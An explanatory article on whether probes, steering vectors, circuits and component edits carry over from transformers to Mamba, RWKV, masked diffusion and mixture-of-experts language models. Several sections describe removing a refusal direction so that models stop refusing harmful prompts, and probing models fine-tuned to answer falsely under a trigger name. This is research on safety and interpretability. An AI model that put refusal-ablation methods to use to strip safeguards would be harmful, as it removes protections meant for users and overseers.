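# Why probes and steering vectors carry over to new AI architectures more readily than circuits and component edits

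## What are the two kinds of method, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network's internal numbers hold and which parts of the network turn that information into an output. These numbers include the weights, which are fixed by training, and the activations, which the network computes for each input. Researchers developed most of today's methods on the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem whether those methods and findings apply only to transformers or to neural networks in general.

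In reports so far, methods that use a direction in a model's activations, such as probes and steering vectors, often work again on a new architecture, while methods that depend on specific parts of the network, such as a particular attention head, often do not. How much this difference means depends on what the architectures have in common and on what counts as working again.

### The transformer layer

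A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that vector is 4,096 numbers long. It is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each of the model's 32 layers makes two additions. With $h$ for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

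$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. It then takes the dot products between the query at one position and the keys at that and earlier positions, scales them, and normalises them to sum to one. These weights set how much of each value the head copies to that position. A fourth matrix writes the result into the stream. Only heads move information from one token to another in a transformer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

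The final vector is the input embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so a researcher can ask what one head contributed. A vector that a researcher adds also reaches the later layers in the same way as a layer's output.

### The Mamba block

Gu and Dao (2023) proposed Mamba, a state-space language model. It is recurrent and replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. It still has a residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to.

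Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out what happens between the reading and the adding. The layer projects the stream into a set of channels and makes a second projection to keep for later. A short convolution then mixes, within each channel, the values at the current token and the three tokens before it. After a nonlinear function comes the state update:

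$$s_t = A\,s_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,s_t + D\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $s_t$ is the recurrent state, the memory that the layer carries from one token to the next. $A$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B$ writes the new input into the state, $C$ reads the state out, and $D$ passes the input straight through. If the state were a single number with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, an input of 1 followed by zeros would give states of 1, 0.5, and 0.25. The layer then gates $y_t$ by multiplying it, element by element, by a nonlinear function of the second projection it kept. Finally, it projects the product back to the width of the residual stream and adds it to the stream.

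The block is "selective" because $A$, $B$ and $C$ change with the input. Each channel computes a step size $\Delta$ from the current token. $A$ equals $\exp(-\Delta a)$ for a learned positive $a$, and $B$ grows in proportion to $\Delta$. A step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, while a large one erases the old state and writes the new input strongly. The later Mamba-2 keeps this arrangement. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the Mamba-2 update as linear, with a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

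A Mamba layer has no heads and no separate MLP, because Gu and Dao folded the MLP's function into the same block. Information moves between tokens through the convolution and the recurrent state. The recurrent state, which carries information along the tokens inside one layer, is easy to confuse with the residual stream, which carries information up through the layers at one token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) describes RWKV, another recurrent design, as alternating a time-mixing module, which uses a form of linear attention, with a channel-mixing module much like an MLP.

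### Methods that need a direction

Many interpretability methods assume linear representation, meaning that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. One can then read the concept with a dot product and change it by adding a vector. Barez and colleagues regard linear representation as a useful approximation for some concepts, but they list counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces.

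A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, which researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. A cheaper way to find a direction needs only averages. The contrastive direction is the mean activation on examples with a property minus the mean on examples without it:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{property}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no property}].$$

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that researchers add to a model's activations $h$ while it runs, to change its behaviour. The new activations are $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

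Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the mean activation is (2, 1) on polite sentences and (0, 1) on rude ones. The contrastive direction is the difference between these means, (2, 0). Its second number is zero because that mean is the same in both groups. A sentence with activation (0.5, 3) has a reading of 0.5 along this direction, which is below the halfway point of 1 between the two groups, so the probe classifies it as rude. Adding half the direction moves the activation to (1.5, 3), which is on the polite side. Researchers can also erase the concept by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which leaves (0, 3).

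These formulas contain no term for a head or a weight matrix. The methods are representation-level: they need activations in which a concept has a direction, whatever parts of the network computed them. They also need a layer at which to read or steer, which people usually find by trying many, but that choice doesn't identify which part of the network computes the concept.

A big enough push in any direction disturbs a model, so a steering experiment needs a random or orthogonal vector of equal size as a control, to show that the effect is specific to the chosen direction. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes this comparison for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Steering a model with its own misalignment direction produced changes of 21 to 51, while the control vectors produced at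 most 2 out of 115. This held in three of the four model families, and the fourth was borderline.

### Methods that name parts

A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that accounts for a behaviour on a task. The standard small example comes from attention-only transformers. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should continue with C. One head, the previous-token head, writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. A second head, the induction head, matches the final B against that information and copies the token there, C. Circuits in larger models are messier. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

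The usual tool for finding such parts is activation patching: replacing an activation in one run with its value from another run, to measure its causal effect. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for instance with a name swapped, and saves the activations. Then the clean prompt runs again with one component $S$ set to its value from the corrupted run. The effect of that component is

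$$\text{effect}(S) = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{clean, with } S \text{ from the corrupted run}),$$

where $M$ might be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If $M$ falls from 4 to 1, that component accounts for 3 of the 4 on this pair of prompts.

Some methods also change the part they have found. An edit at a located layer starts with a search of this kind for the MLP that retrieves a fact, such as the city a landmark is in, and then changes that MLP's weights. The best-known example, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds a matrix of the form $uv^\top$ to the weights, which pushes the output along $u$ whenever the input points along $v$. Many text-to-image generators take in the prompt through cross-attention layers, where the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. A cross-attention edit changes the key and value matrices so that, for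 example, an artist's name has the effect of a neutral phrase.

Circuit analysis and component edits are mechanism-level methods because their results refer to the specific parts doing the computation, such as heads, weight matrices or layers. An edit to the MLP in layer 17 makes sense only in a model whose layer 17 has an MLP that does the computation the edit relies on.

### Procedure, object and finding

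Saying that a method "transfers" can mean that the same procedure works again on another model, that what it produced in one model works in another, or that a finding about one model is also true of another.

Procedure transfer means that the same method works when it is rerun from scratch on a new model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) is an example, extracting every steering direction anew in each of four chat models from three families. Paulo and colleagues did the same across more different architectures when they rebuilt steering vectors in Mamba and RWKV.

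Object transfer is a stronger requirement. The vector, probe or edit obtained in one model must work in another, directly or through a fitted map. A map is usually necessary because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, and rotating all of them together would leave the model's computation unchanged. A second toy model might store politeness along (0, 1), where the vector (2, 0) would be useless. Two real models may also differ in the length of their vectors. So researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix $M$ that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. A steering vector $v$ from model A becomes $M_{A \to B}\,v$ in model B. To apply a probe $w$ from A, they map B's activation $h$ back into A and read it there. Since $w \cdot (M_{B \to A}\,h) = (M_{B \to A}^\top w) \cdot h$, the equivalent probe in B is $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. *Do Probing and Steering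 Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives these formulas.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the direction that makes Llama 3.2 1B refuse requests and carried it through such a map into Llama 3.1 70B. They had fitted the map partly on unlabelled harmful and harmless prompts. The transferred direction was 101% as effective as the larger model's own refusal direction.

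A finding transfers when something learned about one model, such as which step happens where, is also true of another. A possible example comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in four transformers the lens recovers none of the answer for the first 70 to 80% of the layers, then a sharply rising share in the last quarter. The same pattern appeared in a Mamba model and an RWKV model.

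A method can transfer to a new model even if its specific findings do not. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) repeated its Llama 3.3 70B experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, and steering again restored honest answers under a malicious system prompt. But the best layers were about 50% of the way through Qwen, compared with 29 to 40% in Llama, so reusing Llama's layer choice would have put the steering at the wrong layers.

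Mixing up these senses of transfer can by itself produce the pattern in which directions transfer more readily than components. A circuit made of attention heads cannot be carried into Mamba as an object, because Mamba has no attention heads. Comparing that failure with the success of steering vectors rebuilt from scratch compares object transfer with procedure transfer. A fairer comparison would rerun the search for a circuit in Mamba, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a sparse circuit that way.

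### How different is a different architecture?

The smallest step in transferring a method is to another transformer family. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, three of the models in *How Far Can You Steer?*, all have 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 32 attention heads per layer. Llama 2 has 32 sets of keys and values per layer, while the other two have 8, which their heads share. The models also differ in their tokenisers and training, which can affect transfer.

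Some transformers differ more than that. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that this complicates activation patching. A patch in one layer may change which experts are picked in later layers, and the effect of that change is hard to separate from the effect of the patch itself.

Changing how a model generates text is a bigger step. Masked diffusion language models such as LLaDA start from masked positions and fill them in over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. They still use transformer layers with a residual stream, but they have no single next token, whose logit many experiments use as the score.

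Mamba and RWKV replace the attention layer, so they have no heads for a head-based circuit to refer to, but they keep the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues note that one method for reading predictions out of intermediate layers depends only on blocks that normalise their input and add their output back to the residual stream, and these recurrent models share such blocks with transformers.

The largest architectural change is to a model with no residual stream. In an older image classifier such as InceptionV1, each stage of convolutions passes on a new set of activations instead of adding to a running one. A concept may still have a direction at a given stage, but the stages share no common space in which to follow it through the network. Circuit analysis began on this network, which fits slightly poorly with the usual pattern of probes and steering vectors carrying over more readily than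 circuits.

Many papers that report "cross-architecture" results have taken only the first of these steps. The four "architecturally distinct families" in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* are Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma, which are all transformers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* calls its Qwen replication a "second architecture", but the differences it names are 64 layers instead of 80 and a different pretraining corpus, which is not a feature of architecture. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) has a better claim to the phrase, because it applies a steering vector from LLaDA to Llama 3 8B, which has a different generation scheme. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses "cross-architecture" for Llama, Mistral and Qwen but lists Mamba and RWKV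 under a separate heading. It ran only the logit lens on those two and left the steering experiments for future work.

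## Do probes and steering vectors work when rebuilt in a different kind of language model?

Probes and steering vectors usually work when researchers rebuild them from scratch in recurrent, masked diffusion and mixture-of-experts models, although steering often changes behaviour less than it does in a comparable transformer. In the broadest test on recurrent models, Paulo and colleagues reran three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV in April 2024: steering, reading predictions out of intermediate layers, and probing for a correct answer that the model doesn't give. They found that most of these methods work, and the peer-reviewed version, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, keeps that conclusion.

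### Steering Mamba and RWKV

A fair comparison needs a transformer that differs from the recurrent model in little except its architecture. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text collection, SlimPajama, and fine-tuned both for chat before steering them. Their second pair, RWKV-v5 7B and Llama 2 7B, is less closely matched. They fine-tuned the RWKV model themselves but used Meta's chat version of Llama 2, so a difference between the two could come from training as easily as from architecture.

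The researchers used two-option questions about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or change), hallucination, preferring immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to its developers' wish that it use more slang. Each question appears once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. The steering vector at a layer is the difference between the mean activations at these two sets of letters. The researchers multiplied this vector by a number between about −3 and 3, added it to the residual stream, and measured how likely the model was to choose the answer showing the behaviour.

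At the 3B scale, the largest shift in Mamba was about 0.15, on survival instinct, and the largest in BTLM was about 0.2, on hallucination. A shift of 0.15 would take a model from choosing an answer half the time to choosing it 65% of the time. Sycophancy and refusal hardly moved in either model. At the 7B scale, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, but its response was steadier, whereas Llama 2's did not always grow with the multiplier. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because they compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size, but the residual-stream results did not support this.

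These numbers depend on how the researchers chose the layer. For each positive multiplier they reported the layer where the behaviour became most likely, and for each negative multiplier the layer where it became least likely. This is reasonable for testing whether steering can work at all, but it exaggerates weak effects. If steering only changed the probability at random by a few hundredths, the maximum over dozens of layers would still be above the starting value and the minimum below it, so the vector would appear to work in both directions. Running a random vector of equal size through the same selection would have shown how much of the 0.15 to discount, but the study has no such control. The study also found that positive and negative steering had consistent effects across RWKV's layers, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking the extreme layers.

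### Steering the recurrent state

Recurrent models also offer a second place to steer. Paulo and colleagues applied the same averaging to the recurrent state $s$ as to the residual stream:

$$v^{\text{state}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{no behaviour}].$$

Adding this vector to the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Steering both the state and the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of the two effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, steering both did slightly worse.

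The researchers suggest that residual steering already changes the state, which leaves less for state steering to do. The one-number state from the previous section, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, shows how residual steering changes the state. If steering adds 1 to the input at every token, the state shifts by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. This example doesn't explain why state steering would then have less effect, because its update is linear and a separate push on the state would simply add to that shift. For the combined effect to be smaller than the sum of the two, something must level off later in the computation, perhaps the gate that multiplies the layer's output or the conversion of logits into probabilities. The study didn't try to find out which.

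State steering can also take less intervention than steering in the residual stream, where researchers usually add the vector at every token while the model generates. With RWKV-v5 7B, Paulo and colleagues added a state vector once, at the last token before the answer. The prompt asked for a story about dogs. A vector built from a single pair of instructions, one to use French and one to write in English, produced a story in French about a dog called Harry. Another, from a pair about hate and love, produced a story about a pack of sullen, unfriendly dogs. These are selected examples, given without a success rate. The effect may persist because the state holds the change for a long time, or because the first few French words are enough to keep the rest in French.

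*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" to mean scaling selected activations, without finding a direction for any concept. The procedure looks for a layer where a measure of information diversity spikes, which in Mamba-130M is layer 20. Within that layer it selects activations that vary strongly with the step size $\Delta$, which controls how much new input enters the state, and multiplies them by 5 or by 2. Performance rose by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks, with settings tuned once per model on general text. The paper describes a bottleneck in a small number of activation subspaces, but the selection kept 668 of 768 in Mamba-130M, so the intervention amplifies most of the layer. Because the method depends on locating a particular layer and worked when repeated on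 several recurrent models, it is a small counterexample to the idea that only direction-based methods carry over to a new architecture.

Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent or similar ones, are harder to classify. Paulo and colleagues left out one such model, Striped Hyena 7B, because it has attention blocks and so did not meet their definition of a recurrent network.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

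The logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer through the unembedding matrix, can give poor results for a dull reason: earlier layers may write the same information in a slightly different coordinate system from the one the unembedding expects. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction at each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(T_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

Researchers train the matrix $T_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the prediction at layer $\ell$ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. They score the layer's prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the prediction is as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

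Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for RWKV-v4 3B, then compared them with lenses for Pythia, a family of transformers. All of these models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. The tuned lens beat the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

At the same relative depth, however, Mamba's tuned lens had higher perplexity than the other models' at every size, and its logit lens was much worse in the early layers. This is probably because these Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, so reading an early layer mostly returns the input token. Recurrence probably has little to do with it, and a transformer that shared the matrix might show the same thing.

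In April 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* repeated the logit-lens test on Mamba-1.4B and a newer RWKV model with 1.6 billion parameters. It measured how often the lens's top token was the right answer on five kinds of short completion. On sequences such as days of the week, Mamba's accuracy was 77%, which the lens matched at layer 46 of 48. RWKV's accuracy was 75%, which the lens matched at layer 22 of 24. On geography, the lens peaked at 71% on RWKV, although the model's own accuracy was only 50.5%. Both models and the lens scored zero on arithmetic.

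These results make steering in Mamba and RWKV more plausible but don't test it. In five transformers, the same paper found that the lens's best accuracy on a concept predicted how well steering would work for it, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. If that held for Mamba, steering these completions should work best in the last quarter of the layers. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that steering worked best in the middle layers. The two findings needn't conflict, because choosing between two answers that reveal an attitude is a different task from completing "Paris is the capital of", and the 2026 paper also reports that a refusal direction worked from the middle layer of a small Llama model. Still, the lens results aren't enough to identify the best layer for steering a given behaviour in Mamba.

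### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

The third experiment tests whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of Mamba 2.8B and of BTLM-3B for each of eleven true-or-false tasks. Each version was trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appears. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This imitates a situation that worries safety researchers, in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and have to rely on the probe for the rest.

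The test used only questions that Alice and Bob answer differently. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 means the probe follows the truth, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it follows Bob. The table gives the results for the simplest probe, the difference between two means.

| Task | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
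|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hemispheres | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Book authors | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Addition | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Subtraction | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Multiplication | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Modular addition | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Squaring | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Probing works about as well in Mamba as in the transformer. Mamba's higher average comes almost entirely from the science questions, and without them both models average close to 0.77. The probes also fail on the same tasks in both models. The failure on modular addition is unsurprising, since the fine-tuned Mamba scored only 0.59 on the hard questions even with Alice in the prompt. On squaring, the failure lies with the probe, which scored near chance while the model itself scored 0.77.

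Other ways of fitting the probe gave similar results, averaging 0.71 to 0.76 in Mamba and 0.66 to 0.71 in BTLM. (The paper's summary lists 0.52 for one BTLM probe, a logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, but the probe's task-by-task values average 0.71.) Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using labels, averaged about 0.7 in both models when trained on Alice's easy questions, but 0.54 in both when trained on a mixture of all the contexts.

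BTLM did better on one related test. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to a probe's outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose outputs lay far from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with average scores of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM.

A probe can work at a layer where steering fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, and they classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. With 2,304 numbers per activation, a classifier can nearly always find some dividing line, whether or not the model uses it. So the "Bob" probes show that Mamba's activations separate true statements from false ones in a way that carries over to harder questions, but not that Mamba uses that direction when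 it answers.

### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a block of mask tokens and predicts every masked position in parallel. The sampler keeps some of the predictions, and the model runs again on the partly filled sequence until no masks remain. Longer answers take several blocks. Each position in LLaDA can draw on every other position, whereas an ordinary language model is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on earlier ones.

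*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (December 2025) adapted a recipe for finding the direction that makes a model refuse requests. It took 128 harmful instructions, dropping any that LLaDA-8B did not refuse, and 128 harmless ones, and ran each through the model once, with no masks and no generation. It recorded activations at the formatting tokens that come just before and just after the user's instruction. At each layer and each of these positions, the candidate direction is the contrastive direction scaled to length one. The researchers then tried the candidates on 32 other harmful prompts and kept the one that reduced safety most. To apply it they removed the component along $v$ from the activations, at all layers and tokens and in each denoising step:

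$$\tilde h = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

On 100 held-out harmful prompts, steering cut the share of LLaDA-8B's answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 97% to 0%. The share judged safe by a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, fell from 99% to 16%. The second drop is stronger evidence, because a damaged model that produced gibberish would also stop using refusal phrases, but the classifier would be unlikely to label gibberish unsafe. A newer version, LLaDA-1.5, gave similar results. MMaDA, a third diffusion model, refused only 26% of the prompts before steering and 16% after. The study's baselines were the unmodified model and three prompt-based attacks, and did not include removing a random direction in the same way.

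The architecture changed which tokens could supply a useful direction and when steering had the most effect. In a causal model, the tokens before the instruction contain nothing about it, so a direction taken from them is useless. In LLaDA-8B, a direction taken from those tokens left 4% refusals and 19% safe answers, nearly as good a result as using the tokens after the instruction. Steering only in the first denoising steps produced most of the effect, while steering only in the last few had little effect.

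In LLaDA, a direction found with English prompts also worked on Chinese translations, and one found with Chinese prompts worked on English. Refusals fell from at least 86% to 3% or less in both tests. Answers judged safe fell from at least 99% to 31% in the English-to-Chinese test and to 9% in the reverse. Both tests reused a direction within one model, so they help show whether it represents something more general than English refusal phrases, but not whether other models share it.

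To answer that question, the researchers put LLaDA-8B's direction, unchanged, into Llama 3 8B Instruct. They report no measurable change in refusals or safety scores, and conclude that the way a model represents safety depends on its architecture. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because two separately trained models will generally represent the same concept along different directions, even if both are ordinary transformers. The vector fits only because both models' residual streams are 4,096 numbers wide. If it points in an unrelated direction in Llama 3, removing it takes away on average about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length (assuming the activation has no preferred direction), which would hardly affect the model's behavior. A control with two causal transformers, or a fitted map between LLaDA and Llama 3, could have shown whether the direction failed to transfer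 because the architectures differ or because the models use different coordinates.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Steering vectors may carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which keep attention and the residual stream. But the router chooses experts based on the same activations that researchers steer, so a vector that pushes a model towards honesty may also change which experts process the token.

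In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models, including Mixtral, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They measured how often each model gave the true answer the highest probability on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. The unmodified models averaged 41.0%. An ordinary steering method raised this to 42.2%, which is two or three more correct answers per model on 200 test questions.

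Their remedy is to steer only in directions that the router can't see. The router computes its scores as $Rh$, where each row of the matrix $R$ belongs to one expert. If $Q$ holds perpendicular unit vectors that span those rows, the part of a steering vector $u$ that leaves the scores alone is

$$u' = (I - QQ^\top)\,u, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad R(h + u') = Rh.$$

For example, if an activation has two numbers and the router's only row is (1, 0), adding the steering vector (2, 1) would raise that expert's score by 2. The projected vector, (0, 1), leaves the score unchanged. Later layers can turn the change into one that affects their routers' scores, so the method also runs the model once without steering and restores the router scores from that run at selected later layers.

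With routing protected, average accuracy rose to between 43.8% and 58.6%, depending on how the researchers computed the steering vector. A plain difference of means reached 46.5%. The best result came from a method that also adjusts for how each group of activations spreads around its mean, so the 42.2% and 58.6% results differ in more than router protection. A cleaner comparison on Mixtral left four existing steering methods unchanged and only fixed the routing to what it would have been without steering. This restored most of the effect on refusal that the methods had lost.

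Zhang and colleagues also used the method to change single facts, and found that a successful edit can damage other facts. Their strongest version made the new answer more likely than the old one in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. But the share of neighbouring facts that the models still got right fell from 85.0% to 22.9%.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, rebuilt a refusal direction from the whole residual stream in three models and found that it worked in all of them without any protection for the routing. One of the three was Mixtral, where Zhang and colleagues had found ordinary steering weak. The two studies used different methods and different judges. Marbut and colleagues searched over layers and token positions for a direction that removed refusals with little effect on the model's other predictions, which may favour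 vectors that barely affect the routing. That would reconcile the two results, but it is a guess.

The same study also built steering vectors from the output of individual experts. These recovered only part of the effect, and even less when they had to act at the layer that had worked best for the whole residual stream. The experts that the router picked more often for harmful prompts did not reliably supply good steering vectors, and they beat randomly chosen experts in only one of the three models. Part of the refusal signal evidently reaches the residual stream from attention and earlier layers, so a vector built from one expert's output misses it.

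## Is the residual stream still the right place to read and steer?

The residual stream is still a useful place to read and steer, but in Mamba some concepts are easier to read from the recurrent state. In looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, an edit to the stream can lose its effect because the next pass recomputes what the edit changed. Most of the evidence comes from three papers published between July and September 2026, which applied one method, the Jacobian lens, to ordinary transformers, Mamba models and looped transformers.

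### How the Jacobian lens works

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for differences in coordinates between layers, but it computes the correction from the model's derivatives instead of training one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's Claude models.

Take the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to one of its numbers alters the final-layer stream at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with a row for each number in the final stream and a column for each number in the intermediate one. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general use of a direction with whatever that prompt happens to need. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over tokens, later tokens and 1,000 prompts of ordinary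 text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

This one matrix then stands in for all the remaining layers, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into scores for words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. Suppose the stream has two numbers, the final layer scores "France" by the first and "Italy" by the second, and the activation is (1, 0.5). The logit lens puts France ahead, 1 to 0.5. But if the later layers on average add twice the first number to the second, then $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (1, 2.5), and the Jacobian lens puts Italy ahead. (The example leaves out the normalisation.)

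Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one word. In the example, the direction for Italy is (2, 1), and its dot product with the activation is again 2.5. Adding that direction to the stream should make the model more likely to produce the word, so the lens provides a probe and a steering vector for every single-token word without labelled examples.

### What it found in ordinary transformers

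Gurnee and colleagues mostly edited activations by exchanging the coordinates along two words' directions and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen soccer as its sport, swapping soccer for rugby made it answer "Rugby". Across fourteen such categories, the test used only new words that started outside the model's top ten predictions, and 88% of swaps moved the new word into the top five.

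A harder test changes an intermediate step that the model never writes down. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first work out "spider". Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions like this one, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The spider direction might already have contained some "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

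The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing France with another country should change the capital, language and continent the model gives. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of concepts that the lens recovers a global workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which information becomes available for speech and reasoning once the brain broadcasts it widely. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. They claim that the readable content appears in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

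The lens also reads only single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, if at all. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives that the lens favours directions along which a small change grows strongly and coherently. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the derivatives concentrate at short distances between tokens and at a few specific positions. A concept missing from the lens may therefore still be in the activations.

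### Reading Mamba's recurrent state

Because later tokens in Mamba get most of what came before from the recurrent state, a lens on the residual stream might miss a good deal. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted a Jacobian lens to each. Their lens for the state uses the same recipe, with the derivative taken with respect to the state $s$:

$$J^{s}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial s_{\ell,t}} \sum_{t' \ge t} h_{\text{final},t'}\right].$$

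Both lenses map into the final layer's coordinates, so their outputs can be rescaled to the same length and added. Each fit used 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of up to 128 tokens, the same number of prompts as in the original work.

The test used six families of tasks, each with a known intermediate concept, such as the partial result in a sum or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. The researchers converted the concept's best rank in the lens across all layers into a score between 0 and 1. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside the top hundred scores 0. The score measures how well the lens recovers the concept, whether or not the model answers correctly. The results for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 are below.

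| Task | Stream, logit lens | Stream, Jacobian lens | State, Jacobian lens | Stream and state together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

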